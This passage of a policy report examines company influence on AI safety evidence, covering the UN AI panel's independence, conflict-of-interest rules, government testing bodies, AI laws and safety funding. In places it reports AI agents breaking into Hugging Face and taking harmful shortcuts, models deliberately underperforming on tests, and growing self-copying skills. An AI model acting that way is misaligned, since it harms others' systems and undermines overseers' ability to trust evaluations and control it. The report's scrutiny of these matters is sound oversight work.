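Leaving out bias and copyright also makes the report look more like the companies' own safety frameworks, which, as Silva noted, mostly omit discrimination. Company research on bias has declined, and Strauss and colleagues found hardly any papers on copyright. There is no evidence that the companies asked for these omissions. The writers didn't simply adopt the companies' list either, since they kept jobs and human autonomy, which most of the frameworks don't focus on.

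The argument from uncertainty can also support keeping topics such as discrimination in the report. Automated systems already discriminate, and researchers have documented this for years, so governments could act on it with less fear of getting the facts wrong. Dropping such topics removes some of the cases where the evidence dilemma is mildest. In defence of the change, a legislator who already accepts that a hiring program can discriminate gains little from another summary of the evidence, and may have much more use for a careful account of whether AI can help someone build a biological weapon. The extra chapters would also lengthen a report that is already 220 pages long.

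Leaving subjects to the UN panel works only if the panel covers them. The panel had published nothing when the second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out. Five months later, the panel's preliminary report included human rights and environmental implications among its seven areas, according to Xinhua, but none of the seven mentions copyright in its title.

The second edition also covers concentration of power in less depth. It drops the first edition's section on market concentration, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions the subject in his foreword. This is probably the most regrettable cut for anyone concerned about company influence. Bengio told Transformer that the public pays too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians hold on to power.

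### What a review can correct

If companies publicise only favourable results, reviewers can correct the bias by looking for the rest, as Bengio's team did when it turned to medicine and psychology for evidence on lost skills. The team could also draw on new scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, developed by the OECD, and new forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute helped produce. It can therefore do a little more than summarise existing papers, at least on questions that experts can answer without running experiments.

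It can also weigh studies by how trustworthy they are. Suppose six company studies find that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and four university studies find that it blocks 70%. The average of all ten is 85%, which describes neither group. With accurate asterisks, a reader can separate the two groups and ask why they differ. The companies may have used easier attacks, or the universities may have tested an old version of the filter. If the university studies don't exist, the reader has only the 95% figure and an asterisk, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show whether the true figure is 94% or 60%.

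Even a fair summary involves choices. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, while the press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report mentions tasks of multiple hours. Both can be true, because an agent may sometimes complete a long task but reliably complete only short ones. A minister who read only the press release would think the technology more advanced than one who read only the report.

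Disclosure is the easiest thing to improve. The team could apply its asterisk rule consistently and add a second symbol for papers that acknowledge company money, data or computing credits. Checking 1,451 references would take some work and would still miss support that authors don't declare, but readers could at least see when a study depends on company data, as the one on emotional reliance on ChatGPT does.

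The 2026 edition lists evidence gaps in every section, and a public funder could use those lists to decide what research to pay for. But a review can't supply the results of studies that nobody did, such as the research on children in virtual reality that Meta's lawyers allegedly discouraged.

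## The UN scientific panel and the dispute over its independence

Four of the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main job at a large US technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, none of the International AI Safety Report's writers lists such a company as an employer. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, questions whether the panel can stay free of the companies' influence. Other critics object less to the members than to how little the panel has published about their interests and its working methods.

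### How governments designed the panel

The UN General Assembly established the panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their governments or employers. They can inform policy but not prescribe it. They must produce one report a year reviewing existing research, and they can add shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need.

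UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over US objections. Guterres said the panel would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight" to all countries, whatever their technological capacity, according to Euronews (2026). Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the panel anyway, since candidates do not need their own government's support.

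No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The limit on affiliations, which came late in the negotiations, matters because the limit on nationalities does little to keep companies out. Kumar and Palmer are the only members listed under the United States, so at least two of the four who work for US technology companies are listed under other countries. The limit on affiliations applies to each company separately, so Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic could together supply 14 of the 40 members.

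Oweke recalls that governments widely agreed on the need to protect the panel from big technology companies but disagreed about whether to protect it from governments too. Developing countries wanted states to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The governments settled on a vague resolution that doesn't specify how the panel should get its rules of procedure.

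The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, each have a plenary of all member states that sets its rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. The AI panel has no plenary, so the resolution left nobody clearly responsible for writing such a policy.

### From encouraging disclosure to requiring it

The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. During the negotiations, diplomats made disclosure compulsory in the third revision but dropped those adjectives.

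The Assembly adopted nearly the same wording. Every candidate must provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" when nominated, and members must keep disclosing conflicts throughout their terms. These "could include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence".

The missing adjectives probably matter only in marginal cases. A member who owns Nvidia shares should disclose them under either version. But a professor who takes no company money might work in a department that has a large partnership with Google. She might have reported the partnership as a perceived conflict under the second revision, but under the adopted rule she has to judge whether it may affect her impartiality, and she could honestly decide that it doesn't. The change was still an improvement overall, because a candidate with something to hide could have ignored a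 text that only encouraged disclosure.

The Assembly did not say who reads the members' disclosures, whether anyone publishes them, or what happens when a member has a conflict of interest. The second revision invited governments, companies and foundations to donate but didn't say whether their contributions would be public. The adopted text still allows companies to donate, but says that contributions should be public. The negotiators therefore considered making information public, and did so for donors but not for members.

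### What the panel says about companies

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names three steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips, and Nvidia in designing chips for AI. The three largest providers have over 60% of the market in cloud services and in paid access to models. The panel concludes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities, and it lists regulatory capture among the possible dangers.

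The panel also reports that most evidence on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economists have mainly studied advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. Because of this bias, governments have much less evidence on how AI affects, for example, street traders in Lagos.

The panel says that companies largely design the methods for testing the safety of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that for drugs and aircraft, the public largely has to rely on the developers' goodwill.

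The panel supports this passage with a single reference, to the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel, so the two assessments are not independent, and their agreement adds little support for the warning. The warning is still probably right, since it fits what researchers elsewhere have found about access to models and usage records.

Some of the panel's suggestions could also increase countries' dependence on the companies. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the panel warns about concentration while promoting a rapid spread of AI that needs a great deal of private investment. For example, the panel suggests that developers in poorer countries may benefit from preferential access to models and computing credits, which usually work on only one company's platform. But the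 panel also discusses open-weight models, which a company can't take back, and proposes that groups of countries pool their money and computers. McNeil's criticism therefore applies to some of the panel's proposals more than others.

### The case that the panel has not shown its independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed case against the panel's claim to be independent, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They say they have no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity, but they argue, for five reasons, that the public has no way to check whether the panel is independent.

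The first is funding. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. It doesn't say how much each gave, how much came as cash, or whether there were conditions. The amounts matter because if the fund gave $20,000 and Germany gave $3 million, the fund could withdraw without much effect, but if the amounts were reversed, the panel's staff would have good reason to worry about the fund's opinion. Naming the donors only partly meets the Assembly's wish for contributions to be public.

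Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel published no declarations of its members' interests. The preliminary report lists each member's country but not employer, so it doesn't identify the four who work for large technology companies. The panel says its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise is useful protection against a manager who tells an employee what to write, but it is less useful when an employee sincerely shares the company's view, or owns its stock and expects to go back to work there.

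The third complaint is that the panel plays down disagreement, although its job includes documenting it. The panel reports a "broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. It does show where studies conflict. For example, employment has fallen by roughly 15% among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. But the panel doesn't show where its members disagreed. If the four company employees objected to the passage on developers' goodwill, it would be good evidence of independence that the others kept it anyway, and evidence of the opposite if they weakened it to satisfy them.

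Tucker and colleagues also say that the panel never explains its priorities. They argue that it gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which prominent members study, and too little to the harms of existing systems. They are right about the missing explanation, since the panel says only that it chose some of the most pressing issues. Their complaint about balance is less convincing, because the panel devotes whole sections to unequal access, disinformation and human rights, and describes at length how flattering chatbots may have contributed to suicides.

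Tucker and colleagues' last complaint is that the panel warns against developers' self-assessment but relies on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do. Their example is weaker than the general point because the evidence comes from two non-profits. METR estimated how fast AI agents are improving, and Epoch AI supplied data for the chart of test scores. Tucker and colleagues call such evidence "developer-adjacent", which is fair for one test in the chart, FrontierMath, because OpenAI funded it.

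The panel claims that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, and cites two Anthropic documents as support. Anthropic is a natural source on its own policies, but not on whether anyone checks the rest of the industry. The International AI Safety Report marks company work with asterisks, but the panel has no similar marking for its 386 references, so readers have to identify company work themselves.

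Lack of time may explain some of these gaps, though publishing a list of employers would have taken little time. The members first met in March 2026 and had three months to write the report. They worked on it in one three-day meeting and over 60 online ones. They say wider consultation with outside experts will come later.

Tucker and colleagues disclose that their co-author Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. This gives her some stake in how the panel turned out, but it also makes the criticism harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea of a panel.

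### A brief that relied on company disclosures

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), is a good test of how the panel handles company evidence. It concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and lists its sources as disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR, and wider research.

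The public learned of the incident because OpenAI disclosed it in July, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The Assembly had given the panel no power to demand records or question staff, so its ability to check the facts depended on who else had them:

- Facts about what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems came from OpenAI's own records. METR gave the panel a second reading of them, but METR too depended on OpenAI's cooperation.
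- Facts about the damage at Hugging Face came from two companies with different interests, and the panel could compare their accounts.
- Claims about how training can produce unwanted goals came partly from published studies, which the members could judge for themselves.

The panel could not find out about incidents that nobody had disclosed. It acknowledges a version of this problem, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If OpenAI left something out of its account, the panel could learn of it only from METR, Hugging Face or a leak.

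This is a reasonable way to assess an incident, but it isn't verification. According to the United Nations, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said when the preliminary report came out that its findings were "independently verified". The panel's job is to review existing research, so that claim is too strong. The briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, according to Oweke, and the panel published this one as an "advance unedited version".

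In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object mainly to the panel's interpretation, arguing that it treated a company's failure as a fault in a model. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They also object to wording that suggests agents have motives, such as the statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the group's benefit.

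The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was less one-sided than this suggests. Its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The panel also wrote in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that followed from corporate choices about training and deployment.

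The disagreement affects how much a lawsuit could fix. If the cause was poor security at OpenAI, a court could make OpenAI pay for the damage, and other companies would have a reason to secure their own tests. If current training methods tend to produce agents that break rules, a lawsuit against one company would leave much of the problem in place. Both explanations could be true. The panel discussed legal liability but said that applying it to advanced AI raises difficult questions, such as what counts as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues reply that liability for corporate misconduct is already a sufficient basis for action and doesn't depend on contested predictions about catastrophe.

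Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds a similar problem in the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as pursuing "human-defined objectives", while the panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning people. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. The definition, on page 11, is unlikely to absolve a company by itself, but governments may copy it into laws, where omitting people could matter more.

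The choice of subject also supports the earlier complaint about priorities. In July the panel suggested briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but it began with loss of control, a long-standing concern of Bengio's. The panel had said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose, and this incident was one. However, it published no criteria for choosing between an urgent new subject and the ones on its list.

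### Conflict-of-interest rules at other bodies

In September 2026, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel's press release from four days earlier describes the panel's independence from the UN but does not mention members' outside interests.

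A tie to someone who funded a company is usually weaker evidence of bias than a job there, and it may not favour the company. Elon Musk, for example, helped fund OpenAI and later sued it. Published declarations would let readers judge how close each tie is and whether it might create bias for or against the company.

Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with three established bodies that also rely on outside experts. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, is the most open of the three.

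| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes individual disclosure forms in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
| UN panel on AI | Requires disclosure at nomination and during the term; the resolution specifies neither publication nor a reviewer |

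The IPCC's experience suggests that a confidential review may not be enough. In March 2026 its committee reported no conflicts of interest among the people writing its next assessment. A Guardian investigation later identified 20 cases of strong concern among the IPCC's authors, according to the National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. Two lead authors work for Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. One of them is helping to write the chapter on energy systems, and the IPCC lists him under Imperial College London, where he has an honorary post.

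An oil company engineer may know more than most academics about capturing carbon at a refinery, so the IPCC could have good reasons to include authors who work for oil companies. But the committee's finding of no conflicts is hard to understand, because a job at an oil company is a financial tie to the subject. If the IPCC published its authors' disclosures, outsiders could see whether the committee had overlooked the tie or judged it harmless.

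Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules for recusal, where a member with a conflict steps aside from a decision. Recusal would be harder for AI than for drugs. An expert who has worked for one drug maker can sit out the decision on that company's drug and still help with dozens of others. A member who works for Google has an interest in most of what the panel writes about, including cloud computing, open models, chatbots and regulation, so recusal would leave her little to do.

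The panel could instead let company employees supply technical facts and comment on drafts, while other members wrote the conclusions on regulation and market concentration. This wouldn't remove every company tie, because many academics have taken company money too, as Abdalla and Abdalla found. Barring all of those academics would exclude many of the people best able to check a developer's claims, so publishing members' company ties seems more practical than a ban.

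### A commission of executives

Another UN initiative openly includes company leaders. According to Common Dreams, Axios revealed on the day of the panel's preliminary report that the UN and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, were setting up an AI for Good Global Commission. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chair it. The first members included the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, Microsoft's president and an Anthropic co-founder, along with politicians and officials.

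Benioff said the first meeting would focus on AI infrastructure, speeding up AI's impact in areas such as health and education, and trust and safety. Several of the executives work for companies that sell chips or cloud services, so they have an obvious interest in the first two. Their presence isn't capture, because their employers are publicly known and nobody presents the commission as an independent scientific body. The commission is more transparent about its members' employers than the panel's preliminary report, which doesn't list the panel members' employers.

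The two bodies also share an agency, the ITU, which supplied two of the nine rapporteurs who supported the panel's preliminary report. This is another reason to separate the panel's writing from UN agencies, though it is not evidence that the commission influenced the panel.

### Independence from governments

An expert panel can be independent of companies but not of governments, or the other way round. At the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues consider this approval, rather than funding, the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence. In July they wrote that it was unclear whether the AI panel faced anything similar. According to the panel's September press release, its findings need no UN review or approval, and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

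A government that has approved a report line by line can't easily dismiss it later, but the process is slow. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a set of reports, and Oweke says approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. An AI panel on that schedule would still be debating models that were no longer in use.

Government approval can also give companies an indirect way to change the text. A developer that disliked the passage on goodwill could not vote on it, but could ask a friendly government to insist on saying that safety "sometimes" depends on developers' goodwill. Other governments might accept the extra word to finish the meeting. The richer countries in the negotiations refused governments a veto, which also protected the panel from this kind of company influence, whether or not they meant it to.

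The panel is less independent of the UN's own staff. Oweke reports that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, partly because UN bodies compete for money and responsibilities. They wanted to draw on a wider group of agencies, and other agencies do contribute staff, but Gill's office still coordinates the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the secretariat and the office, because the office has its own policy aims. A partial barrier already exists, since the staff who help draft and edit the reports answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

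Governments also keep some influence over the panel's future work. The Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, and the panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. Three of its four named donors are governments. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling donations so that nobody can link a country's money to a particular report.

The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. In the session that begins that September, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel, before the first members finish their terms.

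## Government testing, public grants and legal access to evidence

Governments can help fill the gaps that assessments identify. They can set research priorities, fund the work, get researchers access to models, or compel companies to disclose what they know, but none of the main public efforts does all four.

| Effort | Sets priorities | Pays outside researchers | Gets access to closed models | Compels disclosure |
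|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | For its own work and grants | Yes | If developers agree | No |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | For its own work | Not part of its mandate | If developers agree | No |
| EU AI Act | Indirectly, through the risks it covers | No | By law, for the European Commission | Yes, mostly to the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, through the risks it covers | No | No | Yes, partly to the public |
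| Singapore Consensus | Suggests them | No | No | No |

### Testing by invitation

The UK founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models before and after their release. Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million a year until 2030. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spends the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will be £100 million a year.

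The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and some of its priorities differ from the companies'. For example, it works on control, a topic on which Delaney and colleagues found no papers from three leading developers. It also studies how AI could influence people's views and has published large persuasion experiments in *Science*.

The AI Security Institute's first public analysis of trends, in December 2025, drew on tests of over 30 models. The institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. On its tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could also deliberately underperform when told to, which matters for anyone who relies on test scores.

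According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's analysis presented aggregated results. These can show a trend, but they don't help a hospital choose the safer of two models. The institute also depends on developers' cooperation, which gives it some reason to avoid embarrassing them, though there is no evidence here that it has softened a finding.

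The institute has no legal right to access any model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1.

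Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). By mid-October the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident this would continue but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't treat any arrangement as permanent, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

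The dispute is weak evidence that companies want to avoid British testing, since the request came from a government. But it shows that a voluntary agreement with a company can fail even when the company is willing.

In a speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the state hired Britain's first factory inspectors to enforce them. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, has experts but no law for them to enforce. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

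Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since made a similar complaint. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory access to models and of mandatory incident reporting. The report also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

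The US counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who wants to make the centre permanent by law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

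Even so, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Its agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings. Such tests may protect the public, but Bengio's writers can't cite results that are withheld from them.

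American access is voluntary too. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before other trusted partners get them, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, though Mondaq suggests that few companies will feel free to refuse, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny. The order also puts foreign testers behind the American government. If a company released a model on the day the American review ended, British testers would get it at the same time as everyone else.

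In October, technology executives also agreed with the White House to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This test is narrow, because a chatbot designed to keep people talking for six hours a day could pass it.

### What the law can make a company hand over

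The European Union has gone further than Britain or the US government. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, require access to the model and its source code, and restrict or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

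The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can alert the Commission to a model that may pose a serious risk, which can trigger an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to demand information it needs for its work. The UN panel has no such way to obtain company records. Members of the EU panel must also be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests, as Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel's members to do.

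However, the Act gives university teams no right to study anything, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so much of what it learns may never reach researchers. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable whether it covers incidents inside a company's laboratory.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers vetted by a national regulator the right to request internal data from the largest online platforms, including social media, and search engines to study risks to society. A similar rule for chatbot makers would let outside researchers study usage logs.

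California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on publication. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue that trains the most computationally demanding models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and must regularly send that office summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

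SB 53 makes companies reveal what they have assessed, but it mostly lets them choose the tests. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that discovered its chatbot was making teenagers lonelier could keep the finding to itself without breaking the law. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes public health and fundamental rights, so the Commission has a better basis for asking about such a finding, though neither law can make a company hand over a study it never did.

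### Who pays for independent safety research

Researchers outside companies get money for safety work from governments, the companies themselves and a few wealthy donors. The largest joint fund is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 to support research on making AI systems behave as intended. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the industry's Frontier Model Forum. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

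| Source | Who pays | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, whole budget | UK government | £66 million | 2025–26 |
| CAISSI, whole budget | US government | About $10 million a year | 2026 |
| Alignment Project | British and Canadian public bodies, companies and foundations | £27 million in total | By February 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | The Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists | Over $10 million at launch | October 2023 |
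| Coefficient Giving, call for technical safety research | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | About $40 million | February 2025 |
| OpenAI, compute for research and training | OpenAI | About $8 billion | 2025 |

The last row covers all of OpenAI's research computing, only part of which is for safety. Still, the British institute's annual budget, which also covers staff, would pay for about four days of that computing.

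Some of the public funding in the table is combined with company money. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic backed the Alignment Project from the start. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and OpenAI's £5.6 million made up about a fifth of the total. This seems a fairly safe way to accept company money, because the institute runs the selection and researchers apply to a public body. But because the fund grows through company donations, the institute has a reason to keep donors happy when it chooses next year's topics.

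The National AI Research Resource in the United States also relies partly on company donations, and Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will rely on them more heavily. HM Treasury is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits may cost the companies far less than their face value, and like other credits, they tie the work to the donors' products. The lab's dependence on the two companies could also make ministers more reluctant to regulate them.

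People can also bring company ties into a public body. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Such a body would be hard to staff without people like this, since few others have seen how a large developer works from the inside.

Philanthropic funding is less independent of company wealth than it seems. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's first engineers and a long-standing donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in the company's shares. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, made an initial commitment of $25 billion in October 2025 for health and for making society resilient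 to AI. Even a small fraction of that would exceed every other grant programme in the table.

These donors get richer if the companies succeed, but they don't necessarily fund only flattering research. Tallinn, for example, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The greater risk may be that a few donors share a view of which dangers matter. Foundations can cause industrial selection just as companies can. If three foundations all preferred experiments on deceptive models to surveys of users, they could shift the field toward those experiments.

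### The Singapore Consensus

Agreeing on a list of priorities can make the field less dependent on individual funders' tastes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting in April 2025 with over 100 participants from 11 countries. The organisers included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Dawn Song and the Chinese scholar Xue Lan. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta attended, as did researchers from several government institutes, so companies helped to write the list but didn't control it.

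The document sorts technical safety research into three groups:

- assessing risks, for example by measuring dangerous capabilities
- developing systems that are trustworthy from the start
- controlling systems after deployment, through monitoring and intervention

It also identifies work that would benefit rivals on both sides. A Chinese and an American developer may not want to share a better training method, but both gain from learning how to stop an agent from escaping its test environment.

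The Consensus doesn't rank the three groups or suggest how much money each should get, and almost any technical safety grant fits somewhere on the list, so it is hard to tell whether funders followed it. The Alignment Project opened less than three months later and overlaps with it considerably, but the timing is weak evidence that the Consensus influenced it, since the AI Security Institute had already been developing its own alignment agenda. Because the Consensus covers only technical work, it can't help a funder choose between studying deceptive models and studying doctors who lose their skills.

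### Do assessments change anything?

There is little public evidence that the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel has changed a grant call, a law or a research programme. The report's clearest effect is on the Singapore Consensus, which explicitly builds on it. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. He may well have brought ideas from the report to that work, but it's hard to separate the report's influence from his own.

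California offers the best example of a review that changed a law. After vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to review the evidence. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, introduced early in 2025, originally dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In June, the group's final report recommended more transparency and incident reporting. Wiener added those duties to the bill in July and credited the group. Because he added them after the report came out, this is stronger evidence of influence than a law that merely cites a review. It probably helped that Newsom, who would have to sign the bill, had commissioned the report.

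Governments also seem to listen to their own testers. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter from the AI Security Institute when he called for an international agreement on human control of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute warned in the letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street promises that the institute will publish details of new international standards for other governments to discuss.

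It is less clear that the letter changed Burnham's mind, since he had already promoted the institute at the UN in September as a leader in AI regulation. The letter is also advice from a government body to its own prime minister, without the outside review that an international assessment goes through.

### Governments have agendas too

AI research funded by a government instead of companies would follow that government's priorities. The Pentagon paid for most American AI research for decades, and national security again dominates much of the public work on AI. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A £5 million fund under the institute offers grants of up to £200,000 for research on threats such as AI misuse. The fund's stated aims include increasing AI adoption,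 according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

The American centre's agenda is more openly commercial. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government. Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. Helping the companies is part of the centre's official job, so "capture" isn't quite the right word. But a tester who found a severe fault in an American model would give foreign regulators an argument for the kind of rule the centre is supposed to oppose.

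The centre also evaluates Chinese models, on which it has the opposite incentive. A second government's tests provide a useful check on its results. Both countries have assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and the AI Security Institute found the model's hacking skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the centre had reported a two-year gap, the discrepancy would have been noticed.

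Industrial policy also affects what governments fund. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help British firms win a share of the growing market for testing AI. That could produce more independent evaluators, but the institute may find it harder to say that an industry's tests don't work if it also promotes that industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also prefer that the institute not become a research funder, to avoid overstretching its technical staff. That would be a loss, because its grants are among the few that combine selection by a public body with expertise on the newest models.

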